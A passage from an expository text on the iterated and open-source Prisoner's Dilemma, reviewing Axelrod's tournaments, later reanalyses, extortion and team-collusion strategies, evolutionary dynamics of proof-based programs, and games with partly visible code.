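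Axelrod then published his analysis and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, plus the random program. This time the entrants did not know how long the matches would be. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod said it succeeded because it was "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". It is never the first to defect, responds to a defection by defecting in the next round, cooperates again as soon as its opponent does, and is easy for an opponent to understand.

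Tit for tat never gets more points than its opponent in any match, because it defects only after the opponent has. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, found that it would have come last in the first tournament if Axelrod had counted matches won. (This Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol.)

Tit for tat's first place also depended on which programs happened to enter. The top eight entries were all nice and scored about 600 against each other, so their order depended mainly on two weaker programs, by Graaskamp and Downing, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Rapoport and colleagues reprint the score of every match, which makes it possible to recalculate the totals without either program:

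| Entry | All opponents | Without Graaskamp's | Without Downing's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | **7,568** | 6,971 | 6,971 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi's | 7,507 | **7,197** | 6,906 |
| Nydegger's | 7,288 | 6,855 | **7,130** |

If either kingmaker had been left out, tit for tat would have come second. Rapoport and colleagues also tried a different format, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Across all possible ways of assigning programs to groups, tit for tat won 11% of the tournaments and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%.

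### Larger fields

The final code of Axelrod's second tournament is lost, but a Fortran version of the entries survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got these programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repetitions and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so different random numbers could easily have given Axelrod a different winner.

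The original runner-up, a program by Danny Champion, came only 12th in the reruns by Knight and colleagues. Its surviving code counts the opponent's cooperative moves but doesn't reset the count between matches. The researchers corrected this error for the reruns, but they don't know whether the error affected the original result.

They then added programs from a public library. With one to four added, tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. This is weak evidence of robustness, because almost all of its opponents were still the original ones. Many of the original entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament and wrote programs that cooperate well with it. When Knight and colleagues added all 209 library programs, for a field of 272, tit for tat did not win. The best entry from the 1980s was Borufsen's, in 16th place.

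Borufsen's program resembles tit for tat but can escape a series of mutual defections. Every 25 rounds, it also checks whether its opponent seems to be playing at random or mostly defecting, and if so, it defects. When the researchers reran the original field with 1% of moves flipped at random, these additions helped Borufsen's program come tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

Machine learning produced most of the programs that finished above Borufsen's in the large field. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) introduced this group of programs. One of the best is a table with 64 entries, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Each entry gives the program's next move. An evolutionary algorithm filled in the table by searching for the entries that scored best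 against a large collection of opponents.

Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 programs 50,000 times. Trained programs took the top 11 places, and tit for tat never won. But the trained programs had practised against many of the same opponents, so the result shows how well a program can be fitted to known opponents and is weaker evidence of how it would do against unfamiliar ones.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, looked for features that winning programs share. They ran about 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 programs, varying match length and the rate of random errors. No program did well under all conditions. Programs trained with random errors generally did better under new conditions than those trained without them.

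Glynatsi and colleagues keep Axelrod's advice to be nice, except when there are random errors or the matches are short. They also keep his advice to reciprocate, with more forgiveness when there are errors and less when matches are short. But they reverse his advice not to be envious and not to be too clever. Their winners often took advantage of weak opponents, and many used complicated rules. Winners also tended to cooperate about as often as the average program in their tournament.

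### Sixty entries working as a team

A 2004 contest marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work allowed several entries per participant. A team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 of the 233 entries and took the top three places, according to *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020).

The team's programs recognised each other by playing an agreed sequence of opening moves. Most of them then cooperated in every round with a few chosen programs, which defected and collected the points. The cooperating programs defected against outsiders, which lowered the scores of the chosen programs' rivals.

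Suppose a field of 100 programs contains one chosen program, 19 supporters and 80 outsiders that play tit for tat. The chosen program plays tit for tat with outsiders, and the supporters cooperate with each other. With the standing payoffs, and ignoring the opening moves, the averages per round are:

| Program | Number in the field | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program | 1 | 3.19 |
| Outsider | 80 | 2.62 |
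| Supporter | 19 | 1.35 |

If all 100 had played tit for tat, each would have scored 3. The scheme raises the chosen program's score by 0.19 but lowers the team's average to 1.45, so it makes sense only if the prize depends on rank. Programs can also come to recognize each other by their opening moves without anyone planning it. Knight, Harper and colleagues found this in some programs that they had trained to survive in a changing population (*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, 2018).

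### Extortionate strategies

In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described a way for one player to force an unequal split in a repeated game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, call a strategy extortionate if its gain over mutual defection is always a fixed multiple of its opponent's gain. For a multiple of 3 and the standing payoffs, their formula gives this program:

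```
ExtortBot, in each round after the first:
    if the opponent cooperated in the last round:
        return C with probability 0.6, otherwise D
    else: return D
```

If the opponent cooperates in a share r of the rounds, ExtortBot cooperates in 0.6r of them. Over a long match, the average payoffs are:

- ExtortBot: (1 − 0.6r) + 3r = 1 + 2.4r
- Opponent: (1 − r) + 3 × 0.6r = 1 + 0.8r

ExtortBot therefore gains three times as much as its opponent, whatever the opponent does. The opponent scores highest by cooperating in every round, which gives ExtortBot 3.4 and the opponent 1.8. This is the 60% split from earlier sections. With Axelrod's payoffs, the same multiple gives 3.73 and 1.91. An opponent that adjusts its play to raise its own score will usually end up cooperating fully. An opponent can instead refuse, which lowers both players' scores, and hope that the extortioner demands less.

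Extortion fails when two ExtortBots meet. Each cooperates only after the other has cooperated, and then only 60% of the time, so the chance that either is still cooperating after ten rounds is at most about 1%. Once both defect, each gets 1 per round. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, show that every extortionate strategy has this problem, because none cooperates after mutual defection.

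Cooperation between ExtortBot and tit for tat dies out in the same way. ExtortBot scores 0.4 more than tit for tat does against each unconditional cooperator, but 2 less against each tit-for-tat player. It does better overall only if unconditional cooperators outnumber tit-for-tat players by more than five to one. In Harper and colleagues' tournaments, extortionate programs were among those that won the most matches, but none was in the top 15 by score.

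Extortion can work better against people, who learn during a match. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which extortionate programs scored more than generous ones when the game was long and the human players knew they faced a computer.

### What carries over to a single round with visible code

**Niceness towards a defector loses a small share of the payoff in a long match, but all of it in a single round.** Against DefectBot, tit for tat loses one point in the first round and nothing afterwards, so over 200 rounds it averages 199/200 = 0.995. A program that cooperates with DefectBot in a single round gets 0. This is why CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, is a poor substitute for tit for tat, and ε-grounded FairBot is a better one. With ε = 0.005, ε-grounded FairBot also averages 0.995 against DefectBot,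 because it cooperates unconditionally in one game out of 200.

Tit for tat can respond only after an opponent has already gained from a defection, and it can't respond at all to a defection in the last round. Programs that read each other's code can replace this retaliation with a condition in the code. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so a defector gains nothing from it.

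In a repeated game, a program is clear if opponents can easily infer its rule from its moves. Downing's program tried to do this by estimating how its opponent responded to cooperation and defection. Tit for tat scored 597 against it, close to the 600 for full cooperation, while six of the other nice programs scored only 158 to 309. Among programs that read each other's code, a program is clear if its behavior is easy to prove. A program that searches for proofs is less tolerant of unclear opponents than Downing's, because it has no later rounds in which to improve a rough estimate.

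Sophisticated strategies are riskier when programs can read each other's code than in repeated tournaments. A table with 64 entries is easy to analyse, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a neural network that plays equally well. An attacker who can read the table can also calculate which sequence of moves takes the most points from it, while opponents in ordinary tournaments have to find that sequence by trial and error. High scores against opponents that cannot read a program's code are therefore no evidence that the code is safe to publish.

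In a single round, a program's score depends on which opponents it cooperates with, so matching the average rate of cooperation is not useful advice. Suppose half of the opponents are DefectBots and half are DupocBots. DupocBot cooperates in half of its games and averages 2. A program that tosses a fair coin cooperates just as often but averages 0.5, because DupocBot cannot prove that the coin-tosser will cooperate and so defects against it.

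**Team recognition carries over directly,** as the supporting entries on Manifold showed. The programs no longer need opening moves to identify each other:

```
SupporterBot(opponent):
    # team entry
    if opponent's code is identical to LeaderBot's: return C
    else: return D

LeaderBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code has the comment "team entry": return D
    search for a proof that opponent(LeaderBot) = C
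    if the search finds one: return C
    else: return D
```

LeaderBot gets 4 points from every SupporterBot and otherwise plays like DupocBot. SupporterBot has to compare its opponent's full text with LeaderBot's, because an outsider that passed a weaker test could take its points. LeaderBot can recognize supporters by a comment in their code, because it defects against any program with that comment, so nobody gains by copying the comment. In a repeated game, by contrast, an outsider who learns the opening moves can collect points from the supporters.

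Extortion carries over only in part. ExtortBot relies on an opponent that learns over many rounds that giving in raises its score. In a single round, the opposing program must be able to infer this from the extorter's code, or its designer must have decided in advance to accept such demands. The closest counterpart is InsistBot, which cooperates 60% of the time with an opponent that always cooperates. A designer can stop two copies of InsistBot from clashing by adding a line that cooperates with identical code. Adami and Hintze consider a similar remedy for repeated games but expect it to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition. Nobody can fake identical code, but this test, like CliqueBot's, fails to recognize a program that behaves the same but is written slightly differently.

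In a single-round game, a player can't defect once to test its opponent, as it could in a repeated game, because that defection would be its only move. If the opponent can't detect simulations, a program can instead simulate it several times, which would have helped against the random programs in the 2013 contest. A program that chooses its move by flipping a fair coin passes TwoTestBot's two tests a quarter of the time. If TwoTestBot ran each test ten times and required the right answer every time, that program would pass about once in a million games. But TwoTestBot would then need 20 simulations instead of two, which would make it easier to defeat by wasting its time.

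Forgiving a mistake has no direct counterpart either, because there is no later round in which to resume cooperation. Mistakes can still spread through a chain of simulations, much as they do between two tit-for-tat players. Suppose each run of a program, real or simulated, has a 1% chance of returning the wrong action. Two ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.01 then cooperate only about 66% of the time, because each copies any mistake made further down the chain. Their average payoff falls from 3 to about 2.33. With ε = 0.05, shorter chains raise the average to about 2.71. A designer who expects such errors should therefore choose a larger ε than one who doesn't, although the program will then lose more to DefectBot.

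## How cooperative programs fare in changing populations

A tournament tests a program against a field that stays the same. If designers copy whichever programs earn the most, the field changes, and a program that did well at first may later do badly. Replicator dynamics are the usual model of this process. Programs meet at random, and a program with share x of the population grows at the rate

x × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff).

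In a population of half CooperateBots and half DefectBots, CooperateBot averages 1.5 and DefectBot 2.5, so DefectBots spread. As they do, they run out of CooperateBots to exploit, and eventually every program gets 1.

### Stability, invasion and drift

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, it became widely known through a paper he wrote with George Price a year later. A strategy X is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers who use a different strategy Y can never spread. For every Y, one of two conditions must hold:

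- X does better than Y against X.
- X and Y do equally well against X, and X does better than Y against Y.

The first condition matters most because newcomers start out rare, so nearly everyone's opponent plays X. The second matters only when X and Y do equally well against X. If they also do equally well against Y, their shares change only by chance, which is called neutral drift.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is evolutionarily stable, as *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* points out. A cooperator among defectors gets 0 while they get 1. In the program game, the result depends on which program does the defecting or cooperating:

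| Population | Newcomer | Against the population: resident, newcomer | Against the newcomer: resident, newcomer | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | CooperateBot | 1, 0 | 4, 3 | dies out |
| DefectBot | DupocBot | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | spreads |
| CooperateBot | DefectBot | 3, 4 | 0, 1 | spreads |
| DupocBot | DefectBot | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | dies out |
| DupocBot | CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | drifts |

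DefectBot is no longer evolutionarily stable, because DupocBot does just as well as DefectBot against DefectBot and better than DefectBot against DupocBot. DupocBot is not evolutionarily stable either, because CooperateBot does just as well as DupocBot against both DupocBot and CooperateBot.

CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable, because any other program gets a payoff of at most 1 in a population of CliqueBots. No program that judges opponents only by their behaviour is evolutionarily stable. For example, a copy of DupocBot with an added comment cooperates with the original and gets the same payoffs, so its share of the population can drift. Evolutionary stability therefore favours exact matching for the same reason that strictness did earlier. The philosophers Huttegger and Zollman argue that states which are not evolutionarily stable can still matter a great deal in evolution. A population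 that keeps cooperating while its programs slowly change is a good example.

### The secret handshake

Cooperators could invade a population of defectors even without reading code if they could recognise each other. Robson (1989), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, called this a secret handshake. The version published in 1990 considers games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some with higher payoffs than others. It introduces mutants with a signal that doesn't reduce their payoff. They play the population's inefficient strategy against everyone without the signal and the better strategy against each other. They therefore do as well as the original population when they meet its members, and better when they meet each other.

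Suppose a mutant in a population of DefectBots carries a signal, cooperates with opponents that have the same signal, and defects against the rest. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 1 each for mutual defection and 3 each for mutual cooperation, mutants that make up a share h of the population average 1 + 2h, while DefectBots get 1, so the signal spreads.

This success does not last, because a later mutant can copy the signal and always defect. It does better than the honest signallers, just as a DefectBot with the marker string does better than MarkerBot. These mutants replace the honest signallers, and the population returns to mutual defection, with the signal no longer indicating cooperation. A new signal could start the process again. Unlike mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the better outcome in the games Robson considered is itself an equilibrium, so a player who copies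 the signal has no reason to play differently afterwards.

DupocBot invades a population of DefectBots as the signallers do, with the same average score of 1 + 2h. But a defector cannot gain by copying parts of DupocBot's code, because DupocBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate. A defector that copies those parts gets 1 against DupocBot instead of 4.

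The invasion can be very slow, however. When DupocBots are rare, they almost never meet each other, so their advantage over DefectBot is tiny. With share h, they grow at the rate

2h²(1 − h).

Cooperative programs that start with a small share h of the population need about 1/(2h) units of time to reach half of it. One unit is the time in which a program that earns one point more than average multiplies its share by about 2.7. A starting share of 1% takes about 51 units, and 0.1% takes about 500. In a small population, a single DupocBot has no partner to cooperate with and may disappear by chance before a second one arrives.

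### Imitation by players who recognise strategies

Designers rarely invent programs from scratch if they can copy a successful one. Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, modelled a population in which one player at a time reconsiders his strategy. He usually switches to the best strategy already in use. Occasionally he copies a random player, however badly that player is doing. He can also introduce a strategy that nobody is using, but they assume this is so rare that a single innovation is less likely than all the players changing strategy by random copying.

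The population provably spends nearly all its time with everyone using the same strategy. Comparing strategies in pairs is enough to identify that strategy. One strategy beats another if it earns more in every mixture of the two in which it has at least half the population. A strategy that beats all others prevails in the long run, because it can displace a rival after fewer than half the players copy it by chance, while at least half must copy the rival by chance for the rival to displace it.

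When players can tell for certain whether an opponent uses the same strategy, the winner cooperates with its own kind and punishes everyone else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is CliqueBot. Its average payoffs at share a, with a rival making up the rest of the population, are:

| Rival | CliqueBot gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 + 2a | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 4 − a | 3 − 3a |
| DupocBot | 1 + 2a | 3 − 2a |
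| Another version of CliqueBot | 1 + 2a | 3 − 2a |

CliqueBot beats DefectBot and CooperateBot. When it competes with DupocBot or another version of itself, the program with the majority does better, and the two tie at equal shares. Levine and Pesendorfer expect long periods in which everyone uses one version, with occasional brief conflicts while another version takes over. The test gives no reason to expect CliqueBot rather than DupocBot, but the population cooperates fully if either one takes over.

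Levine and Pesendorfer's result does not require a strategy to do well against every mixture of opponents. If a population contained enough copies of AntiCliqueBot, which defects only against CliqueBot, DefectBot would do better than CliqueBot. They argue that programs like AntiCliqueBot don't affect the long-run outcome because they do badly and disappear before others can benefit from them.

Recognition has to be reliable. Suppose a signal has probability p if the opponent is of the same kind and q if not. In an evenly divided population, cooperating on this signal costs 1 and gives 3 to the opponent. This helps the player's own kind relative to the rival only if

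3p − 3q > p + q, or p > 2q.

If the signal is equally accurate for both kinds of opponent, its accuracy must exceed 2/3. At 80% accuracy, players still mistake copies of themselves for strangers and defect in a fifth of their games, so they average 2.6 instead of 3. *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (2007), the published version, likewise concludes in its abstract that better information leads to more efficient outcomes. Like the fake signallers above, a strategy that always defects and can pass for any other ends cooperation altogether.

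Watching how an opponent treated others is a weaker substitute for reading its code. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, studied randomly matched players who each see a few of their partner's past actions. They added a small share of players committed to fixed strategies regardless of payoff. If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, always defecting is the only equilibrium that survives. If it gains more against a defector, cooperation can survive when players see at least two past actions. With the standing payoffs, the gain is 1 in both cases, so the game lies on the boundary between these results. Cooperation is difficult to sustain in this setting because an observer may mistake a justified defection against a defector for a sign of bad character. DupocBot avoids this problem because it checks only what its opponent will do in the present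 game.

### Eight programs that can read everything

Duclaux and colleagues studied a larger population of programs with different methods. Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, their library contains four programs that run the opponent against fixed test programs:

- TitForTatBot does what the opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
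- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a test program that copies its opponent.

Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and −1, which are the standing payoffs minus 1. Subtracting the same number from every payoff changes neither the equilibria nor the replicator dynamics. With the standing payoffs, their outcomes for long proof searches give the row program the following:

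| | Coop. | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **DBot** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0* | 3 |
| **OBot** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **EBot** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0* | 3 |
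| **DupocBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4* | 1 | 4* | 3 | 4 |
| **CupodBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The asterisks mark two pairings, DupocBot with DBot and DupocBot with EBot, whose outcomes depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths described earlier. Duclaux and colleagues assume by convention that DupocBot's search fails in both, so it defects while its opponent cooperates. If the proofs were short enough for DupocBot to find, both pairings would end in mutual cooperation.

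The researchers then calculated all the equilibria in which each player chooses one of the eight programs, possibly at random. There are infinitely many, but all of them are mixtures of 21 "extreme" equilibria, which fall into three groups:

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Programs used | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 100% | 3 |
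| Partial cooperation | 1 | CooperateBot, OBot and EBot | 61% | 2.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0% | 1 |

To see which of these a population reaches, Duclaux and colleagues ran the replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting mixtures. Every run ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all of them, with a final share of at least 15%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived with it in 955 runs, only TitForTatBot did in 30, only CooperateBot did in 7, and neither did in 8.

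If all eight programs start out equally common, the payoff table gives an average score of 2.03, and only DupocBot, TitForTatBot and OBot score higher. OBot gets most of its points by exploiting TitForTatBot, DBot and EBot. As DBot and EBot become rarer, OBot increasingly depends on TitForTatBot for points, because OBot scores only 1 against DupocBot and against its own copies.

### Why full cooperation needs some DupocBots

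DupocBot has a share of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Two rows of the payoff table are enough to show this. Let c, t and d be the shares of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, which add up to 1. All three cooperate with each other, so each gets 3. The population is in equilibrium only if no other program would get more than 3:

- DefectBot would get 4c + t + d = 1 + 3c, so c can be at most 2/3.
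- OBot would get 3c + 4t + d = 1 + 2c + 3t, so 2c + 3t can be at most 2.

The second condition means that t is at most (2 − 2c)/3. The combined share of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot is therefore at most

c + (2 − 2c)/3 = (2 + c)/3,

and since c is at most 2/3, this is at most 8/9. DupocBot must make up the remaining 1/9. In the limiting case, the population is 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DupocBot, and both DefectBot and OBot would get exactly 3.

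DupocBot's share can be this small because DefectBot and OBot exploit different programs. DefectBot exploits CooperateBot but gets a payoff of only 1 from TitForTatBot, while OBot exploits TitForTatBot but cooperates with CooperateBot. Without any DupocBots, at least one of the two could invade.

### The partly cooperative mixture can be invaded

In the middle group, half of the programs are CooperateBots, a third are OBots and a sixth are EBots. Each averages 2.5:

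- CooperateBot: 3/2 + 3/3 + 0/6 = 2.5
- OBot: 3/2 + 1/3 + 4/6 = 2.5
- EBot: 4/2 + 0/3 + 3/6 = 2.5

A newly arrived DupocBot scores 3, 1 and 4 against the three programs, the same as OBot, so it also averages 2.5. But DupocBot scores 3 against another DupocBot, while OBot scores only 1 against it. DupocBot therefore does better than OBot whenever DupocBot's share of the population is above zero, and it spreads.

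This invasion depends on the outcome of one of the undecided pairings. If DupocBot could prove that EBot cooperates, it would cooperate in return and get 3 from EBot instead of 4. It would then average only 2.33 on arrival and would need more than a fifth of the population to do better than the old mixture.

DefectBot can invade the mixture whichever way the pairing turns out, so the mixture is not evolutionarily stable. DefectBot also averages 2.5 against the mixture and scores 1 against another DefectBot, while the programs in the mixture average only 0.5 against DefectBot. None of the simulated populations ended at this mixture.

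### Cooperators that spread unnoticed

When only DupocBots and CooperateBots are present, every program gets 3, whatever the mix. Replicator dynamics therefore leave their shares unchanged, but in a finite population the shares drift. If one program changes at a time, the chance that CooperateBots grow from a share s to 2/3 before dying out is s ÷ (2/3), or 1.5s. For one CooperateBot in a population of 100, that is only about 1.5%, but new CooperateBots may keep appearing, since they are very easy to write.

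The population becomes vulnerable to DefectBots when more than two thirds of its programs are CooperateBots. If CooperateBots make up a share c of the population, a DefectBot would get a payoff of 1 + 3c, which is 2.5 when c is one half, 3 at two thirds and 3.4 at 80%. Newly arrived DefectBots soon disappear below the two-thirds threshold and spread above it.

They do not spread forever if some DupocBots remain. DupocBot gets 1 from each DefectBot and CooperateBot gets 0, so DupocBots become more common relative to CooperateBots throughout the invasion. Once CooperateBots no longer outnumber DupocBots by two to one, DupocBot does better than DefectBot as well. If p and q are the numbers of CooperateBots and DefectBots for each DupocBot, and p₀ is the value of p when the first few DefectBots arrive, the replicator dynamics give

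q = p₀ − p + 2 ln(p/p₀).

The invasion ends when q returns to zero:

| CooperateBots before the invasion | DefectBots at their peak | CooperateBots afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 63% |
| 80% | 18% | 45% |
| 90% | 65% | 10% |

DefectBots do more damage the later they arrive. If CooperateBots have replaced every DupocBot by then, nothing stops the DefectBots from spreading, and cooperation returns only when someone reintroduces DupocBot or a similar program.

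TitForTatBots can drift among DupocBots in the same way. In that case OBot is the invader, and the threshold is again 2/3.

This is a reason to exploit CooperateBot regardless of how many naive programs a designer expects to meet. Suppose PrudentBot's proofs fit within its search limit. In a population of DupocBots with a share c of CooperateBots, PrudentBot averages 3 + c, so it spreads and drives out the CooperateBots long before their share reaches 2/3. If the proofs don't fit, PrudentBot defects against DupocBot and gets 1 + 3c, the same as DefectBot. CheckedDupocBot, which defects against any program that never uses its input, also drives out CooperateBots but doesn't need the difficult proofs. Once the CooperateBots are gone, though, either program only ties with plain DupocBot, so it can drift out of the population.

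### How much depends on the library and the convention

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulations with other sets of programs and with the opposite assumption about the undecided pairings:

| Programs | Undecided pairings | Populations that reach full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight | searches fail | 100% |
| Without CupodBot | searches fail | 100% |
| With CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot | searches fail | 97.5% |
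| With both trolls, CIMCIC and DIMDID | searches fail | 100% |
| Original eight | searches succeed | 95.9% |

DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except DupocBot. DefectBot earns 4 against it and DupocBot only 1, so it is the kind of program that Levine and Pesendorfer expect to disappear too soon to matter. In these runs it was present from the start, often with a substantial share, and in a few of them DupocBot became extremely rare before DupocTrollBot did. In 23 of the 1,000 runs, the population was still defecting after a billion units of time. By the formula for slow invasions, DupocBot's share in those runs must have fallen below about one in two billion, so it would have died out in any realistic population.

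Adding CIMCIC solved this problem, because DupocTrollBot recognises DupocBot by its text and does not defect against CIMCIC. CIMCIC survived in all of these runs, which also included DIMDID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's. With this library, full cooperation no longer requires DupocBot, because CIMCIC can take its place, and the requirement of 1/9 applies to the two programs together. CliqueBot was not in any of the libraries, and adding it would create a fully cooperative equilibrium that contains neither DupocBot nor CIMCIC.

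When the undecided searches succeed, 41 populations still end in defection, and two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, with mutual cooperation in 52% and 29% of games. Duclaux and colleagues describe the fully cooperative group as unchanged, but their outcomes imply that it shrinks. DBot now gets 3 from DupocBot and still gets 4 from CooperateBot. It would average 3.67 in a population of 2/3 CooperateBots and 1/3 DupocBots, so this mixture is no longer an equilibrium. Only TitForTatBot, from which DBot gets 0, protects against it, and a fully cooperative equilibrium needs at least one TitForTatBot for every three CooperateBots. The 1/9 minimum for DupocBot still holds, because neither DefectBot nor OBot is in an undecided pairing.

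The results also depend on the starting mixtures, which Duclaux and colleagues drew uniformly, giving each of the eight programs an average share of 12.5%. DupocBots therefore usually had plenty of partners from the beginning. The first few DupocBots introduced into a population of DefectBots would have a much harder start. Replicator dynamics also add no new programs and leave out chance, so the simulations could not show CooperateBots drifting past 2/3 after a population had settled into cooperation.

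## When the other program's code is only partly visible

Every program discussed so far receives its opponent's complete code, but many owners would reveal less. A company might let outsiders query its AI model without showing them the weights, or a program might learn only which company built its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues extend the program game to such cases.

### A belief in place of the code

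In this version, each program receives a belief, which is a probability distribution over its possible opponents. A fixed rule assigns one belief to each opponent, and may assign the same belief to different opponents. If the belief always gives the real opponent a probability of 100%, this is the ordinary program game. If every opponent is assigned the same belief, the programs receive no information about which opponent they face, and the players are in effect choosing between C and D in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

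The earlier programs can work with a belief by judging each candidate separately. A program adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and it cooperates if the total is at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. The adapted DupocBot looks like this:

```
TauDupocBot(belief):
    total = 0
    for each program P in the belief:
        search for a proof that P returns C
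            when P's own belief is 100% TauDupocBot
        if the search finds one: add P's probability to total
    if total is at least α: return C
    else: return D
```

Unlike DupocBot, TauDupocBot is exploitable. Suppose its caution is 0.75 and it assigns a 60% probability to its opponent being TauDupocBot, 20% to CooperateBot and 20% to DefectBot. It can prove that the first two cooperate, and their combined probability of 80% exceeds its caution, so it cooperates. If the opponent is DefectBot, TauDupocBot gets 0 even though its proofs were correct, because they were about other programs.

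A caution of 0.85 would have prevented this, at the price of defecting against every real TauDupocBot that produces the same belief. Whether that price is worth paying depends on how accurate the belief is. If the percentages match the opponents that actually produce it, and the other TauDupocBots cooperate only with a program that cooperates in return, the averages are:

- Cooperating: 0.8 × 3 = 2.4
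- Defecting: 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6

Cooperating is better whenever conditional cooperators make up more than a third of the opponents that produce a given belief. The percentages may not stay accurate, though, because a defector that produces this belief gets a payoff of 4. Designers therefore have a reason to write more such defectors, just as they have a reason to paste a marker string into DefectBot.

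TauDupocBot can also lose to a program designed to cooperate. Each proof shows what a candidate does when it is certain about its opponent, but the real opponent acts on its own, possibly uncertain, belief. If both sides set caution to 0.75, a TauDupocBot with a total of 80% cooperates with one whose total is 70%, which defects.

### Deviations that the opponent cannot detect

Some kinds of partial visibility rule out cooperation in equilibrium altogether. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program he starts with and whatever belief it receives, he can replace it with a program that takes the action he wants and produces the same belief in his opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, and neither chooses his program at random, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's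 Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The argument is short:

1. Suppose one player's program cooperates in equilibrium.
2. He can replace it with a program that defects and produces the same belief.
3. The opponent's program receives the same input as before, so it takes the same action.
4. The player gains 1 by switching, so the original pair was not in equilibrium.

Hidden code on one side is enough to cause this. If only player A has undetectable deviations, A still defects, by the same four steps. B would get 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so B defects too. A designer who publishes his own code therefore can't expect an opponent with hidden code to cooperate in equilibrium.

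In black-box testing, each program can run its opponent on chosen inputs but cannot read its code. If a program tests every opponent only against CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, a player can submit a program that passes those three tests and defects in every other game. Adding more test programs does not help if the testing program itself is not among them. ε-grounded FairBot avoids the problem by testing the opponent against FairBot's own code, provided that the opponent can't detect the simulation.

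A test does not have to catch every deviation. If it catches a defector with probability c and the tester then defects, the defector averages

4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c,

which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when c is above 1/3.

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, get the same number, 1/3, in a model without tests or proofs. Each player chooses a number, and his probability of cooperating rises with that number plus γ times the opponent's number. Both players adjust their numbers step by step to raise their own payoffs. With the standing payoffs, players who start near a 50% chance of cooperation move towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3 and towards defection if it is below. The number is the same in both models because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and the other player's cooperation raises it by 3. But Todorov and colleagues assume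 that each player's behaviour can depend on the other's exact number, so their threshold measures how strongly a program responds to what it sees, not how much it can see.

### How much visibility cooperation needs

To measure the effect of visibility, Duclaux and colleagues adapted their library of eight programs to work with beliefs about which program they face, and used two kinds of signal. With behavioural signals, a candidate's probability falls with the number of library programs against which it and the real opponent act differently. With syntactic signals, it falls with the number of edits needed to turn the candidate's code into the real opponent's, relative to the size of the two programs.

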